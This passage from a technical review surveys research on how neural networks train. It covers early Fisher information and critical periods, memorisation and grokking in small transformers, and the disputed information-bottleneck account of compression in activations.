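| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% |
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The CIFAR accuracies are low because these runs used no augmentation. With augmentation and the best learning rate, the penalty still helped in four of five settings, although the gain was below two percentage points in one of these and just over two in another.

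The gains were largest when many labels were wrong. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 30.1% to 51.3%. A ResNet gained less, from 43.4% to 48.0%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, worked better for the ResNet, reaching 51.7%. The penalty probably helps because early in training, a label drawn from the network's uncertain predictions is almost as random as a wrong one. Penalising the gradients for such labels therefore reduces the influence of the wrong labels in the data.

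### How both results can hold

The two teams changed the effective learning rate in different ways. If early weight decay halves the weights of a normalised layer, the effective learning rate and the layer's contribution to the Fisher trace both quadruple. If the experimenter instead quadruples the learning rate itself, the effective rate also quadruples, but the peak of the trace falls because large steps keep the network out of sharply curved regions. If accuracy improves because of a high effective rate early in training, a high peak will therefore go with good accuracy in the first case and poor accuracy in the second.

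This would also explain why the final trace barely correlated with accuracy in Golatkar and colleagues' networks. All the networks had fitted their training data, and confident predictions lower the trace regardless of weight size.

Measurements by Bjorck and colleagues support the point about scale. They compared four measures of final sharpness in networks with different timings of weight decay. Three gave wrong or inconsistent rankings, including one that ranked networks without weight decay as the flattest. Only the fourth, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, gave rankings that consistently matched the networks' accuracies. Nobody in this dispute has similarly corrected the early Fisher peak for weight scale. If the scale explanation is right, this correction should remove the advantage of a high peak, or even reverse it.

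Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slows the rise of sharpness during training. Sharpness measures curvature only in the steepest direction, so this need not contradict a higher Fisher peak. Golatkar and colleagues mention, without a plot, that a version of the Fisher trace that leaves out the output probabilities stayed roughly constant over training. This hints that the peak reflects changes in the network's predictions more than changes in how sensitive its scores are to the weights.

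Penalising the trace provides more than correlational evidence because it changes the trace directly. In a normalised network, training could reduce the penalty just by making the weights larger, but that would lower the effective learning rate, which should hurt accuracy if it has any effect. The gains also occurred in the small convolutional network, which has no batch normalisation. Keeping the early trace low therefore seems to help in a way that the effective learning rate does not explain.

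However, the benefit may not be specific to Fisher information. Penalising gradients for labels drawn at random worked about as well. Before a network has learned much, its predictions are close to random, so the two penalties are then almost the same.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

All these results concern test images of the same kind as the training images. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked at data that differ systematically from the training set, such as corrupted pictures. They used gradual unfreezing, in which only the top layers train at first and the program adds the next block of layers below after every *k* steps. For ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, the accuracies were:

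| Data | Clean, standard training | Clean, gradual unfreezing | Corrupted, standard training | Corrupted, gradual unfreezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.9% | 33.4% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 72.4% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1% | 70.8% | 45.1% | 45.8% |

The gain on MNIST is large, but its exact size is uncertain because accuracy on corrupted digits varied by about ten percentage points between runs. The gains on CIFAR are small. The method also raised a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy from 35.3% to 37.9% on recognising objects in unfamiliar styles of picture.

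In the networks trained from scratch, gradual unfreezing raised the early Fisher trace, and the higher trace went with better accuracy on unfamiliar data. But Liu and Gurevych divide the trace by the number of weights being trained. Freezing the lower layers changes which weights are averaged, so part of the rise may come from how the trace is calculated.

The trace can help to time a change in training even if its height does not predict the result. Unfreezing too slowly reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so Liu and Gurevych set *k* to the step at which the trace stopped changing rapidly in ordinary training. In networks trained from scratch, this choice gave better accuracy on corrupted images than a random *k* 83% of the time.

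### Locating the end of the critical period

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, estimate when the critical period ends from how far the weights have turned away from their starting direction. They plot this distance against the epoch, scale both axes by their maximum values and fit a straight line to every five epochs. They take the period to end when the line's angle drops below 45°, where the distance is growing at about its average speed for the whole run.

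The main test used a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Early epochs contained three randomly altered copies of every image, and later epochs contained only one. To find the best epoch to switch, the researchers completed 200 training runs, one for each possible switching epoch. Switching at epoch 24 gave almost the same accuracy as using three copies throughout, and the 45° rule picked the same epoch. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose 45° based on their initial experiments.

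The rule then cut the training time of a ResNet-50 by 49% to 66% on five datasets. The change in accuracy ranged from −2.36 percentage points on CIFAR-100 to +1.02 on a set of satellite images.

It is less clear that the rule locates a critical period for augmentation. Using three copies of each image also triples the number of training steps per epoch, and the program kept altering the images at random after the switch. The experiment therefore measures when extra training is most useful.

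Fukase and colleagues also found that late training can greatly affect accuracy. After the supposed end of the critical period, they cut each epoch to 1% of the images. Restoring the full augmented data for just the final epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100.

### Whether the fall itself helps

At face value, Golatkar and colleagues' correlation supports the fifth claim. Their networks had different peaks but similar final values, so those with the highest peaks also had the largest falls, and they were the most accurate. However, smaller weights could produce the same pattern even if the fall had no benefit.

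The Fisher penalty is a better test, and its results count against the claim. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched it on after delays ranging from 1 to 128 epochs. A short delay sometimes helped, but with a late start the penalty no longer made up for a learning rate that was too low. If networks generalised because their Fisher information fell, forcing its trace down late in training should have worked too. Networks penalised from early on did better, although their trace never rose as high and so had less far to fall.

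In another experiment, they trained one ResNet with strong regularisation and one with weak regularisation for 20 epochs, then continued each in eight runs, all with weak regularisation. The runs that started from the network with the lower trace tended to end in flatter regions of the loss surface. Final flatness can thus result from the early phase, as Achille and colleagues suspected in 2018. However, all eight runs in each group share a single starting network.

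The evidence therefore favours the narrower claim that avoiding very high Fisher information early in training can improve generalisation in image classifiers. It gives little reason to think that the later fall in Fisher information also improves generalisation. Researchers could test this directly by letting the trace of the Fisher information matrix reach its normal peak and then keeping it from falling, while holding the effective learning rate fixed.

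## Three meanings of memorisation and the order in which networks learn

"Memorisation" has three meanings in research on how networks train, and whether networks memorise first depends on the meaning used. For Achille and colleagues, a network memorises when its weights take in a lot of information, whatever that information is about. Most researchers who study generalisation use the word for fitting individual examples that share no pattern, such as pictures with random labels. With language models, it can also mean matching how often words and short word sequences occur in the training text.

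A network can do any one of these without the others. Random labels for ten photographs, drawn from ten classes, contain only 33 bits, so a network can memorise all of them while storing very little. A language model that has learned how often each of 50,000 words follows every other word stores a table of 2.5 billion entries, yet it may be unable to reproduce a single sentence from its training data. Another model might reproduce one phone number but have stored nothing about word frequencies.

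Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide the information in a model's weights into information about its particular training set and information about the process that generated the data. On random data, which offer nothing general to learn, models in the GPT family stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. When separate models were trained on larger and larger text datasets, they memorised more until this capacity was full, and then began to generalise. Because this sequence compares models trained on datasets of different sizes, it does not show what a single model learns first.

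### Shared patterns before single examples

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and compare it with training on real data. In one experiment, they trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With images of pure noise, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. The network had therefore learned patterns within one epoch that fit some real images better than others.

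They then gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. The network learned the general patterns first and the odd examples later. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of performance on real data. The Fisher penalty had a similar effect in later work by Jastrzębski and colleagues.

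Arpit and colleagues also measured complexity as the share of images for which a tiny change could flip the predicted class. On held-out images, this share grew during training and then levelled off. On the training images, it rose and then fell, because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing an image away from the decision boundary after the network has classified it correctly. Growing confidence therefore produced a curve similar to that of the Fisher trace, and it could explain the fall in the trace too.

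Training time is a less reliable sign of memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found that larger datasets took more epochs to fit, and the increase was much steeper for noise than for real data. But *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained on random labels needed to see each example fewer times as the dataset grew, even when the images were random pixels. Learning one arbitrary label can apparently make it easier to learn another. Networks that had fitted the same random labels still made substantially different predictions on new inputs.

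Later work describes the order of learning in terms of statistics. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first use the average value of each pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together, and only later use more complicated relations. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by changing CIFAR-10 images just enough for their pixel averages and pairwise relations to match those of another class. To a person, an edited aeroplane can still look like an aeroplane. After 1,024 training steps, when it had seen each training image two or three times, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class. A network that ignored the edits would have assigned far fewer to that class than the 10%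 expected from guessing. Later in training, the networks relied less on these simple statistics.

Belrose and colleagues found a similar order in the Pythia language models, which matched the frequencies of single words and word pairs within the first few hundred training steps. Memorisation in the third sense can thus happen very early, but it involves learning patterns that many texts share.

Deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones, which suggests one reason for this order. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that they memorise noise late. A mislabelled image is a weak pattern because nothing else in the dataset reinforces it. It is less clear that networks prefer simplicity as such. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent.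 *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, adds that networks may just favour frequent patterns, which tend to be the simple ones in natural data.

The order also holds for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed to produce good new samples did not depend on the size of the dataset, while the time before memorisation began grew in proportion to the dataset's size.

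All this contradicts "memorise first" if memorising means fitting single examples. It is compatible with a rapid early rise of information in the weights, because general patterns also take bits to store. The average images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes consist of 30,720 numbers, which take up about 246,000 bits at eight bits each, without compression. Storing every training label takes 166,000 bits, so a network that learned only the average images could hold more information than one that had memorised all the labels. Ordinary image classifiers thus mostly learn general patterns during the "memorisation phase", which fits the early peak in Fisher information in the networks of Jastrzębski and colleagues.

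### Grokking: when memorising does come first

Grokking is the clearest case of a network that fits individual examples first and generalises much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how this happens in a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. It soon labelled its training pairs perfectly, but it took about 10,000 epochs to do well on the others.

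A lookup table would fit the training pairs but be useless for new ones. The general solution that the network eventually found treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of each possible answer *c* is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big)$$

where *k* takes the five values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the α's are positive weights. Take 100 + 50, for which the right answer is 37. Then *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, every angle is a whole number of turns, and all five cosines equal 1. If the α's are all 1, the score is 5. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. The five waves agree only at the right answer.

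Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. The network performed no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

They could then look for the general solution at earlier points in training, using two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the output, and shows how good the general solution is by itself. The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and measures performance on the training pairs, so it shows how well the network can manage by memorisation. Training divides into three phases:

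| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss barely change |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops |

During circuit formation, the network gradually moves from its lookup table to the general solution without a visible change in performance. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation.) Test accuracy jumps long after the general solution begins to form because accuracy depends on the whole output, and on new pairs the leftover memorised part adds misleading scores that can outweigh the right answer. The restricted loss improves earlier because it leaves these scores out.

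Weight decay drives the change in these networks. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) explains this as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, in which weight decay favours the circuit that produces equally strong scores with smaller weights. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never did without any regularisation. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

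Researchers have to know the finished solution before they can use the two measures to look for traces of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes this limitation as typical of such progress measures.

Grokking also fits Achille and colleagues' account of information in the weights. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result and recorded its size. The size rose while the network memorised and fell as it generalised, so here information in the weights does increase with the fitting of single examples. Without regularisation, the size stayed high and the network never generalised.

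Other measures of complexity mostly show the same pattern. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) counts the linear pieces of a network's function near its data. Training on more randomly labelled digits made the rise in this count last longer and delayed the later changes, which is good evidence that the rise reflects memorisation. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses a related measure, which decreased between memorisation and generalisation in three small tasks, but in one of them it briefly rose again after the network had generalised.

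### Does compression cause the jump?

When complexity falls at about the same time as test accuracy jumps, the fall could be a cause or a consequence of the jump. To find out which, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. A matrix with *k* equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of *k*.

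They trained 30 one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 fitted their training pairs within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Because of this spread, they could test whether compression follows memorisation or generalisation. The effective rank of the matrix feeding the network's hidden units fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether that happened early or late. The correlation between the two times was 0.99.

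In these transformers, compression is part of the transition to generalisation. It "follows" generalisation only if generalisation means reaching 95% test accuracy. Compression began on average 1,900 steps before that point, when test accuracy was about 34%, and was more than a third complete when accuracy reached 95%.

From step 4,000 onwards, effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15% to 23% in seven that memorised but never generalised. Mehendale and Chopra left out the earlier steps because strong weight decay erases the random starting weights, which lowers the rank by itself. Six of the seven networks trained with weaker weight decay, which might by itself have made their rank fall less. The seventh had the same settings as the networks that grokked. Before those networks generalised, their effective rank was about the same as the seventh's at the same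 step, and afterwards it was far lower.

To test cause and effect, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one matrix from the start. They did this by writing the matrix as a product of two thinner ones, which changes how it trains even when the rank is unrestricted. Their control therefore used the same product form at full rank. The table shows how many of five runs grokked:

| Limited matrix | Full-rank control | Rank 32 | Rank 24 | Rank 16 | Rank 8 |
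|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into the hidden units | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Embedding of the input numbers | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the first matrix and 8 in the second, so most of these limits were high enough to allow it. Yet limiting the first matrix made grokking earlier on average only at rank 8, where just one run succeeded, so that result is weak evidence. Limiting the embedding usually prevented grokking. With five runs per setting, the details are noisy, as the embedding's result at rank 24 shows.

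In a simpler network with one hidden layer, the control, which used the product form alone, brought grokking forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Adding a rank limit of 64 delayed grokking to step 2,450. Without the control, the rank limit would have seemed to speed up grokking considerably, because the only comparison would have been with the ordinary network.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. Their interventions show that low rank is not enough to bring grokking about sooner, but not that the transformer could generalise without compressing. Testing that would require keeping its rank high during the transition. The simpler network provides some evidence that compression is not always needed, because its effective rank rose slightly as it generalised, and 99% of the eventual fall came after it had reached 95% test accuracy.

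In the same network, greater confidence could be mistaken for compression. After the network had generalised, the number of directions needed to preserve its test accuracy dropped from 110 to 65, but the number needed to preserve its actual outputs stayed at about 122. The correct answers now outscored the wrong ones by a wider margin, so more of the matrix could be removed before any prediction changed. In the transformers, by contrast, the number needed to preserve the outputs fell from between 27 and 53 per matrix to between 8 and 13.

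### One two-phase process?

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that all deep networks first fit their data quickly and then slowly discard irrelevant detail. In their view, three phenomena reflect this process. One is grokking. Another is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows or trains for longer. The last is the two-phase account of activations based on the information bottleneck, a theory that a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest of the input. They call the second phase a form of forgetting that is critical for generalisation, which closely resembles the claim of Achille and colleagues.

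Their evidence comes from small transformers that learned two tasks, division modulo 96 and the multiplication table of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In the division task, the network had fitted its training data after about 5,000 steps and generalised at about 100,000. Around the end of the fitting phase, test error began its second descent and the activations began to lose information about the input. The second task showed a similar pattern, with later times.

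Grokking and double descent are almost bound to coincide, because test accuracy and test error are computed from the same predictions in the same run. Only the information measurement could have shown a different timing, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh do not state how they estimated it or how many runs they made. They also read the times off plots with logarithmic scales, where events thousands of steps apart can appear to coincide. Their results come from two algorithmic tasks, which cannot support a conclusion about deep networks in general.

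Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect two of the phenomena with a more precise mechanism. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's internal representations of all training images in a class to shrink towards a single point. If unseen images of the class also cluster more tightly, they become easier to classify, and the representation contains less irrelevant information about each image. Under certain assumptions about the network and its starting weights, Sakamoto and Sato prove that gradient descent fits the data and collapses the classes within times of the order of

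$$\tau_{\text{fit}} \sim \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}, \qquad \tau_{\text{collapse}} \sim \frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}$$

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε₁ and ε₂ say how complete each process has to be. With λ = 0.01, collapse can take about a hundred times as long as fitting. These times are long enough for each process to finish, but the theorem does not rule out a faster collapse. In experiments on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay did bring collapse and generalisation forward together.

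Sakamoto and Sato's theory also undermines part of the broader proposal. In the first phase of the information-bottleneck account, the activations gain information about the input. Sakamoto and Sato point out that this need not coincide with fitting the training set, and need not happen at all if the untrained network already preserves the input well. The two first phases can therefore occur separately, even if the later phases share a cause.

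### How typical grokking is

Most demonstrations of grokking use conditions that favour a long delay. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, weight decay alone halves a weight about every 700 steps. Each step uses the whole training set, so even the fastest network needed 6,500 passes through its data, compared with 160 for Achille and colleagues' control network. Sakamoto and Sato made the starting weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking on handwritten digits, and their network still recognised only 88% of new digits after 100,000 steps.

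Grokking does not require strong weight decay, however. Mehendale and Chopra's simpler network grokked at the same time with or without it, and de Mello Koch and Ghosh used no weight decay. More generally, grokking depends on whether memorising is faster than finding the general solution.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how quickly small transformers generalise and memorise. They timed how long each model took to learn division modulo a prime number, and how long a model of the same size took to fit an equal number of random labels. Small models, including some with more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, found the general solution faster than they could memorise, and generalised without any delay. Larger models memorised much faster, and grokking began to occur consistently at roughly the size where memorisation became faster than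 generalisation.

The time needed to memorise depended almost entirely on the share *f* of a model's estimated capacity that the random labels would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}$$

According to a curve fitted to one family of models, a model that has to fill a tenth of its capacity needs about 37 epochs, and one that has to fill half needs about 3,100. The order of learning can therefore depend strongly on the size of the network relative to its data.

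Larger primes produce larger training sets. Song and Ye predicted from the trends at primes up to 139 that no model size would grok consistently at primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs, although some runs may have grokked. Their training sets at those primes contained fewer than 20,000 examples, less than half as many as CIFAR-10. Memorising first is therefore far from universal, even in the kind of task that made grokking famous.

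## Whether networks compress their activations late in training

The information-bottleneck account that de Mello Koch and Ghosh build on resembles that of Achille and colleagues, but it concerns a network's activations instead of its weights. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists the rise and fall of Fisher information in the weights among the findings of two-phase learning. But researchers have disputed the evidence for compression of the activations since 2017, and much of the dispute is about whether the measurements are meaningful.

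### The information plane

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an input *X* and the activations *T* of a layer, it is

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T)$$

The entropy *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the input before the activations are known, and *H*(*X*|*T*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of 3 bits. If the activations reveal only whether the input was among the first four or the last four, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

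The information plane is a graph with *I*(*X*; *T*), the information a layer *T* holds about the input *X*, on the horizontal axis and *I*(*T*; *Y*), the information it holds about the label *Y*, on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves during training, up as the layer gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input. In theory, the best layer lies as far to the left as possible without losing information about the label.

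Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these paths for a small fully connected network that narrowed from 12 inputs to 2 outputs. Its hidden units used tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the synthetic task, each of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits had one of two labels, so the label could account for at most 1 of the 12 bits in the input. The paper used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, only to examine gradient statistics, although some later papers say the network was trained to classify those digits.

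The layers first gained information about both the input and the label, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the average gradient was large compared with its variation between batches, so the weights drifted in a consistent direction. From around epoch 350, the variation dominated and the weights' movement became more like diffusion.

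The two phases still appear in teaching material. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes them as a fitting phase and a compression phase, but says that getting finite values in the information plane generally requires an extra choice, such as how to group the activations into bins.

### A quantity that does not change

That choice matters because the true mutual information cannot change in a network like the original one. The network adds no randomness, and tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers. So for almost any setting of the weights, each of the 4,096 inputs produces its own pattern of activations in every layer, even if two patterns differ only in the tenth decimal place. The exact activations therefore identify the input, and *I*(*X*; *T*) is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. With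 continuous inputs, it is infinite.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the changes in the published plots must be estimation errors. When they repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves for all layers approached a constant 8.3 nats (12 bits).

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell into. A single-unit example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how this binning can produce two phases. The unit multiplies its input by a weight and then applies either tanh or the rectified linear function (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The eight equally likely inputs are the whole numbers from −4 to 4 except 0, and each bin is 0.2 wide.

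| Weight | Binned information with tanh (bits) | Binned information with ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With tanh, the true value is 3 bits in every row, because the eight outputs always differ. The binned value rises as the growing weight spreads the outputs over more bins, then falls as they cluster near −1 and 1, where tanh saturates. With ReLU, the true value is 2 bits in every row, because all four negative inputs give zero. The binned value reaches 2 bits and stays there, since ReLU has no upper limit for the outputs to cluster near.

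The example has no labels and no training, so a growing weight alone can produce apparent fitting and compression. The amount of compression also depends on the bins. If they were ten times narrower, the last tanh value would be 1.8 bits instead of 1.0.

### Saturating units and the first replies

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues calculated the same effect exactly for a tanh unit with normally distributed inputs in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). As the weight grows, the binned information rises and then drops towards 1 bit, because nearly every input ends up in one of the two outermost bins.

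Saxe and colleagues then tested real networks. Using the original code, they reproduced the two phases with tanh, but when they replaced tanh with ReLU, the binned information about the input rose throughout training. Larger networks trained on MNIST showed the same contrast with a different estimator, which treats each activation as if it had Gaussian noise added. They stress that a better estimator cannot settle the matter, because getting a finite number requires assuming bins or noise that the network does not have.

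Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied to Saxe and colleagues during the public review of the 2018 paper, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) write in *Information Bottleneck* that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Another team later used its own estimator and saw both phases in the disputed ReLU example.

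Other work suggests that ReLU networks compress under some conditions. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the estimator to the range of the activations. According to Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, they found that compression did not always occur with non-saturating activation functions and depended on the initial weights. The thesis also cites a study in which ReLU networks compressed on MNIST with weight decay but not without it. This result is consistent with the size of the weights driving the measurement, though weight decay could also remove information in other ways.

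By 2020 the literature was divided. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of how the information changes during training. Lorenzen and colleagues summarised its table as showing compression in six studies, no compression in five and mixed results in nine. Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the five, which used infinitely wide networks because their information can be calculated.

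A simple count of this kind has limited value, because Geiger shows that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. Shrinking all the activations by a fixed factor affects the estimate in the same way as widening the bins. He thinks the plots usually show geometric compression, meaning that the activations become small or form tight clusters. De Mello Koch and Ghosh's paper therefore has a serious gap, because it does not describe its estimator.

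### Networks whose information is finite

One way around the problem is to study networks in which the mutual information really can change. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to the output of every hidden unit during training and use. Small amounts of noise barely affected performance. A convolutional network made about 50 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test digits without noise, and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

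With noise, two inputs become hard to tell apart when their activations lie close together, so the mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues trained the original tanh network on its original task with noise and found real compression. In the fifth layer, information about the input grew until about epoch 28, while the activations for different inputs spread apart. From around epoch 80, the activations gathered into clusters that mostly contained inputs with the same label, and the information fell. The binned measure followed the same trend, so the 2017 plots did track clustering. The neural collapse that Sakamoto and Sato describe is an extreme form of this clustering.

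But whether clustering shows up as a loss of information depends on the amount of noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues increased the noise, the units still saturated and the activations still clustered, but compression almost disappeared because the noise had already blurred together the inputs that would later share a cluster. The noise therefore plays much the same role as bin width, except that it is part of how the network works.

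Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that rounded each activation to one of a limited number of values before passing it to the next layer. Because later layers received only the rounded values, they could calculate the information exactly on the synthetic task, which has just 4,096 possible inputs. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. The compression in tanh networks was therefore not an artefact of binning, and Saxe and colleagues were right that compression is not universal.

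Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, took this approach to its limit by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. They also showed that an ordinary dataset is large enough to give reliable estimates only for small layers. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 possible patterns, about as many as 10,000 test images can cover reliably. A layer of 20 units has about a million, so nearly every image gets its own pattern, and the estimate stays near its maximum (13.3 bits for 10,000 images) whatever the network is doing. By this standard, many earlier measurements were unreliable even when the true value was finite. For one 8-bit network in the study by Lorenzen and colleagues, a reliable estimate on MNIST would have needed about 10³⁵ images.

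Nothnagel and Geiger therefore studied almost only narrow layers. They trained 375 networks on four datasets for 3,000 epochs each and compared the information at the end of training with its highest value. In most experiments, it had fallen by at least a quarter. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to tell ten equally common digits apart, so its activations had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit.

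This is the best evidence so far that layers can lose information about the input, but it does not match the original sequence well. In all three networks that the paper shows in detail, this information was highest in the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the difference arises because small random weights produce random patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, which carry a lot of information, but in a tanh network they produce small activations that fall into a few central bins. Binning may therefore explain the rise in the first phase as much as the fall in the second. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the information about the input dropped before the information about the label had risen much, reversing the order of the two phases.

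### Compression and generalisation

Even if compression occurs, networks may not need it to generalise. Saxe and colleagues tested this with deep linear networks that learned from a "teacher", a linear network with fixed random weights. The mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. None of them compressed, but some generalised well while others overfitted, depending on how much data they had relative to their size. Compression also did not ensure generalisation, since tanh networks trained on only 30% of the synthetic data overfitted while their information about the input kept falling.

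Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their noisy tanh network. Its test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of its layers were still compressing. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they barely stretched their inputs, stopped the units from saturating. Compression disappeared, the test loss no longer rose, and accuracy went from 97% to 98%. The network therefore did not need to compress to reach this accuracy, but a gain of one percentage point on a toy task does not show that compression does harm, and the penalty may have helped in other ways.

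Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks add many more comparisons. For each layer of each type of network, they varied the strength of weight decay and correlated the final information about the input with accuracy. A negative correlation means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. The results ranged from −0.76 on MNIST to +0.86 on FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothes. Of 19 correlations, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant. (Two of the positive ones come from layers that were too wide for a reliable estimate.)

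Their explanation is that a layer can lose information in two ways, by discarding irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task. Very strong weight decay makes a layer useless, so the sign of a correlation can depend on how much of the tested range of weight decay was too strong. The results therefore show that a low value of *I*(*X*; *T*) is a poor guide to accuracy unless one also knows what the layer has lost, but they do not show that compression is usually harmful.

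In another experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the correct answer. The network's information about the inputs as a whole never fell, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then shrank while it was still learning to use the other 30. The network therefore discarded information it did not need, as the information-bottleneck theory suggests it should, but this happened during fitting rather than in a separate phase afterwards, and the usual information plane could not show it.

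In 2020, Geiger reviewed the literature and judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. The results on binary networks also support this conclusion.

### The role of gradient noise

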